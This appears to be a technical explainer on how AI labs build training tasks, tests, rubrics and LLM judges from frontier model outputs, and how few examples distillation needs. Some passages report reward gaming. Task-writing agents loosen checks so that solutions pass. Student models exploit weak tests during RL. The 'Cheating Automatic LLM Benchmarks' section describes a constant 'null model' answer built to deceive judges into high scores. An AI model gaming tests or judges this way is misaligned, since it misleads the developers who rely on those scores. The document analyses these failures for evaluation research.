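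Next, the agent writes a simple task, a program that solves it and one that checks the solution. The solving program can use the tools but can't read the database directly, so a student can't bypass the tools either. If the check rejects the solution, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if necessary. In one finished task, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the hotel's price. A proposed trip can be checked with a few comparisons, even though finding one takes a long search.

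DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50, the model that wrote the tasks succeeded 12% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62% for GPT-5. So a model can write tasks that it usually fails and that are hard even for stronger models, which weakens the case for buying tasks from a frontier provider. RL on DeepSeek's tasks alone substantially improved an early version of the model on three outside tests of tool use, while RL on only coding and search tasks did not.

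*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two projects that use agents to create tasks. In Scale-SWE, separate agents build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break a command-line system that another agent must repair. *SynthTools* (2025) has language models simulate the tools as well, which produced 6,800 environments and 79,925 checkable tasks without any real software behind them.

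It is hard to find out which models write the tasks for leading open-weight models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data as central to agent training, but that the developers released neither the data nor a detailed procedure. *Agent World Model* (2026) addresses this gap with an open pipeline and 1,000 environments in areas such as shopping and finance.

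### Tests that accept wrong programs

Contest websites have tens of thousands of programming problems, but most keep their tests private. A model asked to write substitute tests tends to produce small inputs, because it can't reliably type out a valid list of 100,000 numbers. A program that is far too slow for the real contest will pass these tests.

He and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs that generate the inputs instead. Some programs produce random inputs as large as the problem allows, and others produce inputs designed to make a particular bad solution fail. In one problem, the task is to find the longest walk along a row of squares of varying heights without stepping up. A slow solution handles 100,000 random heights easily because every walk soon ends, but it times out when the heights fall steadily from first to last. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions that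 agreed with one another.

The difference was largest on hard problems. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for the hardest group, only 8% of the programs that passed GPT-4o's directly written inputs were correct. Of those that passed all the kinds of input together, 56% were correct. Each set accepted 95% of the correct programs. According to He and colleagues, the directly written inputs are like those in KodCode, a dataset in which models write the questions, solutions and tests.

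The reliability of a pass depends on the student as well as the tests. If a share *p* of attempts is correct, and the tests accept a share *a* of the wrong ones and reject a share *b* of the correct ones, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

He and colleagues measured *a* and *b* on problems without a human solution, the situation a lab would face if a model had also invented the problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote inputs and outputs together, as in the earlier AceCoder project, the tests accepted 32.5% of wrong programs and rejected 2.6% of correct ones. In their own method, Claude wrote a slow but simple solution to compute the outputs for small inputs, plus one input of maximum size to catch slow programs. This cut the rates to 17.7% and 2.2%. With these better tests, a program that passes is 85% likely to be correct when half the student's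 attempts are correct, but only 23% likely when 5% are, so rewards are most often wrong on problems the student has barely begun to solve.

To see whether this affects training, He and colleagues ran RL twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student, once with their tests and once with tests from TACO, an older dataset. Before training, the student solved 38.5% of 105 new problems on a single attempt and 56.2% within ten. After training with TACO's tests, it solved 37.0% and 57.1%, and with He and colleagues' tests, 39.4% and 64.8%. The single-attempt differences amount to one or two problems, but the gap between the two runs within ten attempts is about eight problems.

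TACO's tests also rejected about a fifth of the Qwen model's correct programs. One program divided two numbers correctly but failed because it printed more decimal places than the expected output, and TACO requires the text to match exactly. About a quarter of He and colleagues' problems needed a special comparison rule, which GPT-4o also wrote.

A stronger test writer helped on the hardest problems. Among programs that passed, 93% were correct when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, 87% with the open-weight Kimi K2, 84% with GPT-4o and 77% with Qwen3-Coder. On easier problems, the four were within about three points. The method mattered more than the model, since an older prompting method with GPT-4 reached only 28% on the hardest problems. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found no advantage for proprietary models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 43.8 at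 catching faulty programs, while GPT-4.1 scored 36.5. Human experts remained well ahead of all the models.

### Checking one task before training

Suppose a model inserts a bug into a function that merges overlapping room bookings. The working code keeps the later of two end times with `end = max(end, next_end)`, and the model changes this to `end = next_end`. A booking from 9 to 12 and another from 10 to 11 should merge into one from 9 to 12, but the broken function returns 9 to 11.

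The bug has to make at least one test fail. If the project's only test merges a 9–11 booking with a 10–12 booking, the broken function still gives the right answer, so the lab must discard the task or have the model write a test with one booking inside another. Restoring the original line must then make every test pass, preferably on several runs, since some tests fail at random.

The tests should reject trivial solutions but accept any correct one. A function that always returns 9–12 would pass a single test, so the lab adds another in which 8–15, 9–10 and 14–16 merge into 8–16. If the bug report doesn't specify the format, a student may return the correct times in a slightly different Python data type, and a strict comparison will reject them.

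The student also must not be able to look up the answer. The original line may remain in the project's version history, and the bug report may quote it. The coding pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has an agent test each finished environment and remove traces of the solution before packaging it.

The last check is difficulty. With eight attempts, RL learns from a task only if some succeed and some fail. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of that is

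$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is over 99% when *p* is 50%, 64% when it is 12%, and 8% when it is 1%. DeepSeek's rule of one success in 100 attempts is lenient. A task with a 1% success rate passes 63% of the time, but the student will usually learn nothing from a group of eight attempts at it. A task also stops being useful once the student always solves it, so a lab needs harder tasks as training goes on.

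Nearly all these checks run on the lab's own machines, so a cheap model whose tasks fail more often may still cost less per usable task. But the checks can't catch every flaw. When the same model writes the solution and the checking program, both can contain the same misreading of the task. In DeepSeek's procedure, the agent can also resolve a disagreement by loosening the check, and a student model that exploits the loose check would count as having solved the task.

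### Rubrics

Medical advice and explanations of science can't be tested by running them, as code can, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions. A model received each question with a reference answer, wrote an average of seven or eight criteria, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, these labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met.

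One of their published examples would fail the checks above. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence choosing ethanol. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall. Under the rubric's weights, an answer that chooses benzene but meets every other criterion scores 0.81. The reference answer scores 0.36 because it meets only the pitfall criterion and the one for choosing the right solvent. Part of the question is also about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric rewards explaining how they work.

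RL on such a rubric would favor completeness over correctness, as happened with the medical student model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. A lab could reduce the problem by giving no points unless the answer meets the essential criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes another approach. It uses automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and it worked better than either method alone. Models also seem to be poor at predicting mistakes, since removing the pitfalls from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics left their student model's score unchanged at 37.2%.

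A rubric can make a small judge more useful, because the judge no longer has to work out what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues trained students with four judges, each with and without rubrics:

| Judge during training | Student's score with rubrics | Student's score without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

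With rubrics, the smallest judge came within 1.2 points of GPT-4o mini. It also beat two larger Qwen judges, so differences of about a point may be noise. GPT-4o mini is also a weak standard, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that it gave too much credit even with a rubric.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. They created the training data by having a language model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and write criteria that explained the difference. They kept a rubric only if the model picked the preferred answer when applying it.

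This pair averaged 70.1 across a range of tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 71.3 with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini and 64.9 without rubrics. The original Qwen model, prompted to write and apply its own rubrics, averaged 57.7, so most of the small pair's performance came from fine-tuning. Taking a majority vote of five judgments raised the small pair's average to 73.0, above that of the two proprietary models together.

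Those proprietary models are also small, so neither project shows that a rubric makes a small judge as good as a frontier judge. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter open-weight judge on people's written reasons for their preferences, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4 on one of the same benchmarks, RM-Bench. The gain over ordinary RL was largest on subjective questions, where the verdict depends most on which criteria the judge chooses.

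The choice of rubric writer made a modest difference. Gunjal and colleagues' student scored 34.2% with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers, compared with 32.7% for Qwen 72B, the best open-weight writer. Reference answers helped more, raising the score with o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics by human experts. HealthBench supplies reference answers that clinicians have approved. In a field without such answers, a lab could buy them from a frontier model and have a cheaper model write the rubrics, but Gunjal and colleagues did not test this combination.

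## Proprietary judges in benchmarks and everyday model development

A lab trains many versions of a model and keeps only a few, so it has to compare whole models as well as score single attempts with tests and rubrics. When a frontier model makes those comparisons, its judgments influence which versions the lab keeps, even if none of its text enters the training data.

### How selection passes on a judge's preferences

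Suppose the follower lab trains eight versions of its student, each on a different data mix. On the 500 reserved problems, a frontier judge compares each version's answers with the current model's. The lab keeps the version with the highest win rate, trains eight new versions from it and repeats the process.

A version's true quality is the win rate that the lab's users would give it over unlimited prompts. Let this vary between versions with a standard deviation of σ, and let a limited set of prompts add random error with a standard deviation of τ. If both are roughly normal, the chosen version's expected advantage over the average version is

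$$\text{gain} = c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for eight draws. With σ at two points and 500 comparisons per version, τ is about 2.2 points and the gain is 1.9 points. The measured lead averages 4.3 points, because the top version usually owes part of its score to chance.

Five such rounds would add about 9.5 points if the versions kept varying as much. Choosing one version out of eight conveys at most three bits, so the judge would contribute at most 15 bits over the five rounds, far less than a single purchased solution contains. But the lab would use those bits to decide which of its own data and settings to keep.

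A judge's biases reach the model in the same way. Suppose the judge also rewards length or formatting, which shifts the versions' win rates by another two points, independently of quality. Each round then adds about 1.6 points of quality and 1.6 points of length or formatting bias.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Three public benchmarks made this kind of comparison routine. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the judges that they and a multilingual offshoot originally used:

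| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | None; scores from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1; Gemini 2.5 for the official leaderboard |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 in each of 23 languages | Aya Expanse 8B | GPT-4o |

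The opponent's answers are stored, so only the tested model and the judge have to run. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each new model's answers with answers the judge itself generated earlier.

The main attraction of automatic benchmarks was speed. Zheng, Pang and colleagues write in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a new model can take weeks or months to collect enough human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They add that a high win rate on automatic benchmarks helps to promote a new model.

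### Which benchmarks still need a proprietary judge

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests in its main index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, five of them, with 60% of the weight, need a named proprietary model as a grader. These are the graders for the nine tests and for two separate medical ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Grader |
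|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini models |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Tests and GPT-6 Luna |
| GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | Long documents, factual knowledge, expert questions | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line work | Tests |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | Programs that check the final state |
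| CritPt v2 | Research physics | The benchmark authors' grading server |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | GPT-4.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical conversations | GPT-5.4 |

In some benchmarks, the grader only checks whether an answer matches a reference answer, which a much weaker model could often do. A rival would learn more from a grader's judgments of whole projects or medical advice.

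Other benchmarks use open-weight judges. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, uses GPT-OSS-120B. *ListQA* regraded three Claude models' answers five times, and no model's score changed by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's grades were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Lushtaku and colleagues reran the older benchmarks with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B as the judge. They tested judges against human votes on 2,000 comparisons between 20 strong models, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemma and the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Flash both scored 0.17, but Gemma cost $0.25 per 1,000 judgments and Gemini cost $0.47. The proprietary GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.11. These scores are low, but the researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 comparisons by hand. They did not test the most expensive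 proprietary judges.

Arena, which runs the voting site, trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. It reports that the model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. But few labs have that many votes, and Arena is describing its own product.

### Questions, reference answers and simulated users

A frontier model can also write or select the contents of a benchmark. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how language models picked Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from large collections of real conversations without human involvement. Machine translation then turned those prompts into m-Arena-Hard. For the second version of that benchmark, Lushtaku and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the answers that a tested model's answers are compared with.

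Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer to each prompt before it compares two responses. If that answer is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct response, and a lab that selects model versions by these scores will keep those that share the judge's error.

A lab needs to buy questions and reference answers only once. It can then use a cheap open-weight model to check the answers of each new version of its model against them, much as it can reuse purchased tests and rubrics in RL.

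Benchmarks with simulated users require continuing access to the model that plays the user. In the τ-bench series from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer whom the tested agent has to help. Each customer message depends on what the agent just wrote, so the lab cannot store the conversation in advance. Replacing the model that plays the customer can also change the difficulty, for example if the new one gives details unprompted that the old one gave only when asked.

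### A constant answer that beat real models

Zheng and colleagues tested how far a judge's scores can depart from quality by building a "null model" that gives the same response to every question. Human raters would never prefer its responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the best verified real model won 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where the best real models scored 82.6 and 8.96.

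The researchers designed the text to deceive the judge and did not need to see the test questions. Simply asking for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. An honest lab is unlikely to produce such text by accident, although student models have found their own tricks during RL.

Length is a more ordinary problem. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for it by estimating how strongly the length of an answer affects the judge's choice, then calculating the win rate for answers of equal length. In a simple version,

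$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + c\,d)$$

where *q* is the advantage from everything except length, *d* is the difference in length, *c* is the strength of the bias and σ is the logistic function. The corrected win rate is σ(*q*). If a model wins 65% of comparisons and its longer answers account for 0.4 of the total inside the parentheses, its corrected win rate is about 55%.

Correcting for length can inflate a score. The null model's text was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Arena-Hard v2.0 adjusts for formatting as well as length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had less length and position bias but retained some, so newer judges still need such adjustments.

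### Judges that favor themselves and their relatives

A judge that rates its own answers highly is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the other judges did. Showing or hiding the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding them does little to remove it.

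The size of the bias varies widely. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to overrate other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Strict criteria may reduce the bias. Artificial Analysis found minimal family bias in a panel that grades legal documents against pass-or-fail criteria, but it still averages the grades from three companies' models as a precaution.

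*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can favor a student because the student learned from the judge's outputs, a related bias that matters more for distillation. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one student on each model's answers. They compared the students in pairs, using both students' teachers as judges.

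The leakage score measures how far each teacher's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' ratings of that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, but Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. The score averages this excess across the two students.

| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
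|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −1.5% | 1.0% |

These are the Arena-Hard results. If both teachers were equally biased, a score of 37.1% would mean that each gave its own student a 69% win rate and the other's student 31%. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama show that those two judges rated the students similarly, perhaps because they reward similar styles.

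The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher. It was strongest in the smallest students, possibly because they mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. So if the follower lab trains on Claude's solutions and has Claude choose between versions of its model, the versions trained on the most Claude-written data may win because of their style. A judge from an unrelated model family, or a sample of human ratings, could reveal the problem.

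Preference leakage also casts doubt on some older evidence for distillation, such as GPT-4's high marks for Vicuna, which had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

### When the provider retires or changes the judge

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first Arena-Hard. GPT-4, the judge for MT-Bench, was due to follow on October 23. Researchers can still download the prompts and the baseline models' answers, but they can't repeat the original measurement on a new model through the standard API.

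GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench and the default judge for Arena-Hard v2.0, will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI lists October 14, 2026 as the notice date, three months before the shutdown, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

In an August 6 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o, the open-weight Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge on three tests. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The same update revised another test, so the new judge may not account for the whole gain. Artificial Analysis updated its published scores to match, but a reader who compares a July score from one source with a September score from another could still mistake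 the change in method for progress.

Changing the judge can do much more damage than that. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals:

| Change of judge | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% |

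Some of this turnover comes from random variation in the judges' scores. But the new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each. Qwen and Mistral both became more lenient on average, so the newer judges were not consistently stricter.

A lab can correct a uniform shift in scores by adding or subtracting a constant. If the new judge ranks the proposals differently, the lab has to rescore everything, and if it gives nearly every proposal the same score, the lab should not use it. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these problems with about 200 calls on a prepared set. The check requires access to both versions, so a lab with a closed judge has to run it before the old version shuts down, while a lab with an open-weight judge can keep a copy of the old version.

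### Leverage and restriction

Using a judge to choose between versions of a model takes few queries. Comparing eight versions on 500 prompts takes 4,000 calls, or 20,000 over five rounds. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and each judgment is 500, using Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge would cost about $144 per round. Live grading in a medium-sized RL run would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A frontier judge's advantage over a cheaper one may still be small. If the cheaper judge decides on merit half as often and otherwise picks at random, the measured differences between model versions shrink by half, and the lab can compensate by using four times as many prompts. At the price Lushtaku and colleagues give for Gemma, 16,000 comparisons would cost $4. Extra prompts cannot fix a bias or reveal errors that the cheaper judge always misses, so a frontier judge should matter most for difficult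 expert work. None of these studies compared models selected during training by a frontier judge with models selected by an open-weight judge, so the actual size of the advantage is unknown.

A provider would find it hard to distinguish a rival using its model as a judge from ordinary product testing, whatever its terms allow. Independent evaluators send traffic that looks far more suspicious. For every model it tests, Artificial Analysis needs 6,375 judgments from GPT-5.6 Luna for GDP.pdf, 3,000 for AA-Omniscience and 1,000 for HLE-Diamond. Each request contains another developer's output and a grading template, as a rival's would.

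A provider could block grading requests from everyone except approved evaluators. That would also block small research groups and ordinary customers, and rivals could still read the published scores of their released models. Those scores arrive too late to help a lab choose between unreleased versions, but the lab can use them to decide what to improve next.

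## How few frontier outputs each use needs

Choosing between versions of a model takes a few thousand verdicts from a frontier model, and grading a medium-sized RL run takes about a million. The number of frontier answers that a student model can usefully imitate varies more widely. Some students have improved greatly after training on 1,000 examples, while others were still improving after a million.

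### A thousand examples or fewer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a research collection. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and rated them as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In a separate test, increasing the amount of Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not improve a smaller model's answers.

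Teaching a model a single behavior, such as holding a conversation, can take even fewer examples. LIMA's original training set contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After training with 30 added example conversations, it failed on 1 of 46. People wrote these examples, so a lab that only wants a model to behave like an assistant may not need a frontier model.

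Later projects tried the same approach with reasoning and agent work. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested their student models on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks.

| Project | Training set | Student | Before | After | Same student, other training sets |
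|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 Gemini traces | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 with a random 1,000; 53.3 with all 59,000 |
| LIMO | 817 solutions by open-weight models and people | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5 | 57.1 | 50.2 with 114,000 from OpenThoughts; 6.5 with 100,000 from NuminaMath |
| LIMI | 78 GPT-5 agent runs | GLM-4.5 | 45.1 | 73.5 | 47.8 with 10,000 coding-agent runs |

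Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. The student trained on them solved four more of the 30 contest problems than a student trained on random questions, and one fewer than a student trained on the full pool. With so few problems, the true difference between the chosen 1,000 and the full pool could be anywhere from 13 points in the small set's favor to 20 points against it. The small set's clearest advantage was that training took 7 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full pool.

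The team used far more frontier outputs than the 1,000 the student trained on. Gemini answered all 59,029 questions before the selection, which favored questions with long traces. To find hard questions, the team also had two Qwen models attempt about 51,600 of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the attempts, roughly 100,000 in all. A lab could spend less by grading with an open-weight model and buying traces only for the 24,496 questions that neither Qwen model solved. That would still be about 24 times as many traces as the student trained on.

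Ye and colleagues narrowed tens of millions of problems down to 817. The solutions to these came from people, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models, so the large gain needed no closed model. The s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's and described the new student as better. These experiments show how few examples a student needs, but not that a frontier model has to write them. Their results are also hard to compare, because the same Qwen model, before fine-tuning, scored 26.7 in one project's test and 16.5 in the other's.

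To make LIMI's training data, four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 tasks, repeating each until it succeeded. The recordings averaged 42,400 tokens. The student model improved greatly on AgencyBench but much less elsewhere. Its average across seven scores from other benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 45.6 with the project's command-line tools, and from 48.7 to about 50 without them. The paper illustrates its demonstrations with a request to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, which is nearly identical to one of the ten AgencyBench tasks. Even if that request was not among the 78, the training tasks clearly resembled the test. Xiao and colleagues did not collect runs of the same 78 tasks from an open-weight agent, so it is unknown how much GPT-5 mattered.

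### Why so little can be enough

The usual explanation is elicitation, meaning that the base model already has the skill and the examples make it use the skill by default. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Muennighoff and colleagues extended this to reasoning. A base model was trained on many worked solutions, some with false starts and corrections, and can write similar ones, but it rarely does so unprompted.

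Reasoning habits recur throughout an example set, as ChatGPT's tone did in the imitation data of 2023. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the word "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per response in an updated, 800-example version of LIMO. That makes about 60,000 demonstrations of stopping to reconsider in the whole set.

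The same researchers tested whether base models could already use such a pause. They took failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway, inserted a sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" and let the models continue. The models reached the right answer more often than when they continued from the same point without the inserted sentence, although it did not identify the mistake.

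A few hundred examples can also remove the habit. The researchers told several models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct solutions. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model fell from 80.0 to 43.3 on AIME 2024. Training on its own correct solutions is unlikely to have erased much of its mathematical knowledge.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured elicitation in bits, as the length of the shortest program they could find that makes a given model reach a given score. Any prompts, training examples or added parameters count as part of the program. Before adaptation, their pretrained models solved no more than 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter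 Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Such short programs worked because pretraining had already supplied nearly everything the models needed. When the researchers applied their methods to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random parameters, it never scored above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

Repeating the examples also matters. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on 400 reasoning traces, repeated 128 times. This model scored 12 to 26 points higher on three tests than a copy trained once on 51,200 traces, with the same number of updates. Much of the difference came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The student finished 24% of its answers after one pass over the large set, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller one.

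A lab can therefore get more from each purchase by training on it repeatedly, until the student correctly predicts nearly every token in the set. But this student had learned from more than the 400 outputs, because Olmo 3's midtraining data already included reasoning traces, some written by OpenAI's models.

### When a small set fails

Small training sets do much less for a weak base model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 models of the same size on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5, which is older and had less mathematics and code in its pretraining, scored 10.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5.

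In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs*, training on the 800 examples in the updated LIMO set raised the scores of three Qwen base models by up to 2.6 times but made other models of similar size and initial accuracy substantially worse. The models that got worse gave words such as "Wait" far lower probabilities than the rest of the text, so they would almost never have written those words themselves. This fits the finding that students learn best from traces that differ from their own writing without being too unfamiliar.

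New knowledge is harder to supply in a small set because most facts need their own examples. A thousand solutions can teach a model to check its algebra, but not the contents of a field that its pretraining left out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that the last gains required far longer programs than the first. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 270 times as long, and a 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

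Results for larger reasoning sets are consistent with this. OpenThoughts' 7-billion-parameter student kept improving as its training set grew to 1.2 million examples. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, the first 1,000 examples raised the AIME 2024 score by 23 points, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored another 23 points higher. The teachers and problems differed, so this is only a rough indication that the first thousand examples improve scores about as much as the next several hundred thousand.

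Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments suggest that the value of extra data depends on the teacher. The researchers quadrupled the number of training updates and looked for the best mix of examples and repetitions. The share of problems the student solved at least once in several attempts rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher. A better teacher may therefore matter more to a lab buying 100,000 outputs than to one buying 400.

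Small reasoning sets may also teach a student to imitate long reasoning more than to benefit from it. The s1 team raised its student's score from 50.0 to 56.7 by inserting "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores came from cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the score. Models trained with RL, by contrast, learned to use extra reasoning to exceed their earlier peak.

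Long agent tasks provide the clearest evidence that small training sets can fall short. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from solving 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified to 57.8% after training on about 60,000 successful runs, and its gains flattened only after 48,000. *daVinci-Env* reports that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training and had not leveled off when training ended, for two sizes of student model in two harnesses.

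Choosing runs carefully does not seem to make up for having too few. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning of Code* (2026) compared training on random runs with training on the highest-rated ones. Doubling the number of runs from 500 to 1,000 reduced the student's prediction error about 18 times as much as choosing the highest-rated runs did. Selection began to matter at 2,000 runs, where it reduced the error by 3.6%. The researchers measured how well the student predicted the recorded runs, which is only indirectly related to how many tasks it would solve.

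A student can learn more from a practice task than from a recording because it can attempt the task many times. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a project called LIMR gained at least as much from RL on 1,389 selected mathematics problems as from RL on the full set of 8,523. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a student agent trained by self-play on repair tasks derived from a set of source tasks. It scored 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro with 101 source tasks, few enough for a lab to write by hand, and 33.3% with 1,000.

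### How much information an output carries

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and a rubric with eight yes-or-no criteria carries at most eight. For text, the amount depends on how well the student could already predict it:

$$\text{bits}(y) = -\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the SFT loss expressed in bits. If the student's loss on a 10,000-token trace averages half a bit per token, the trace carries 5,000 bits. The follower lab's 80,000 scores, at 3.3 bits each, would carry no more information than about 53 such traces.

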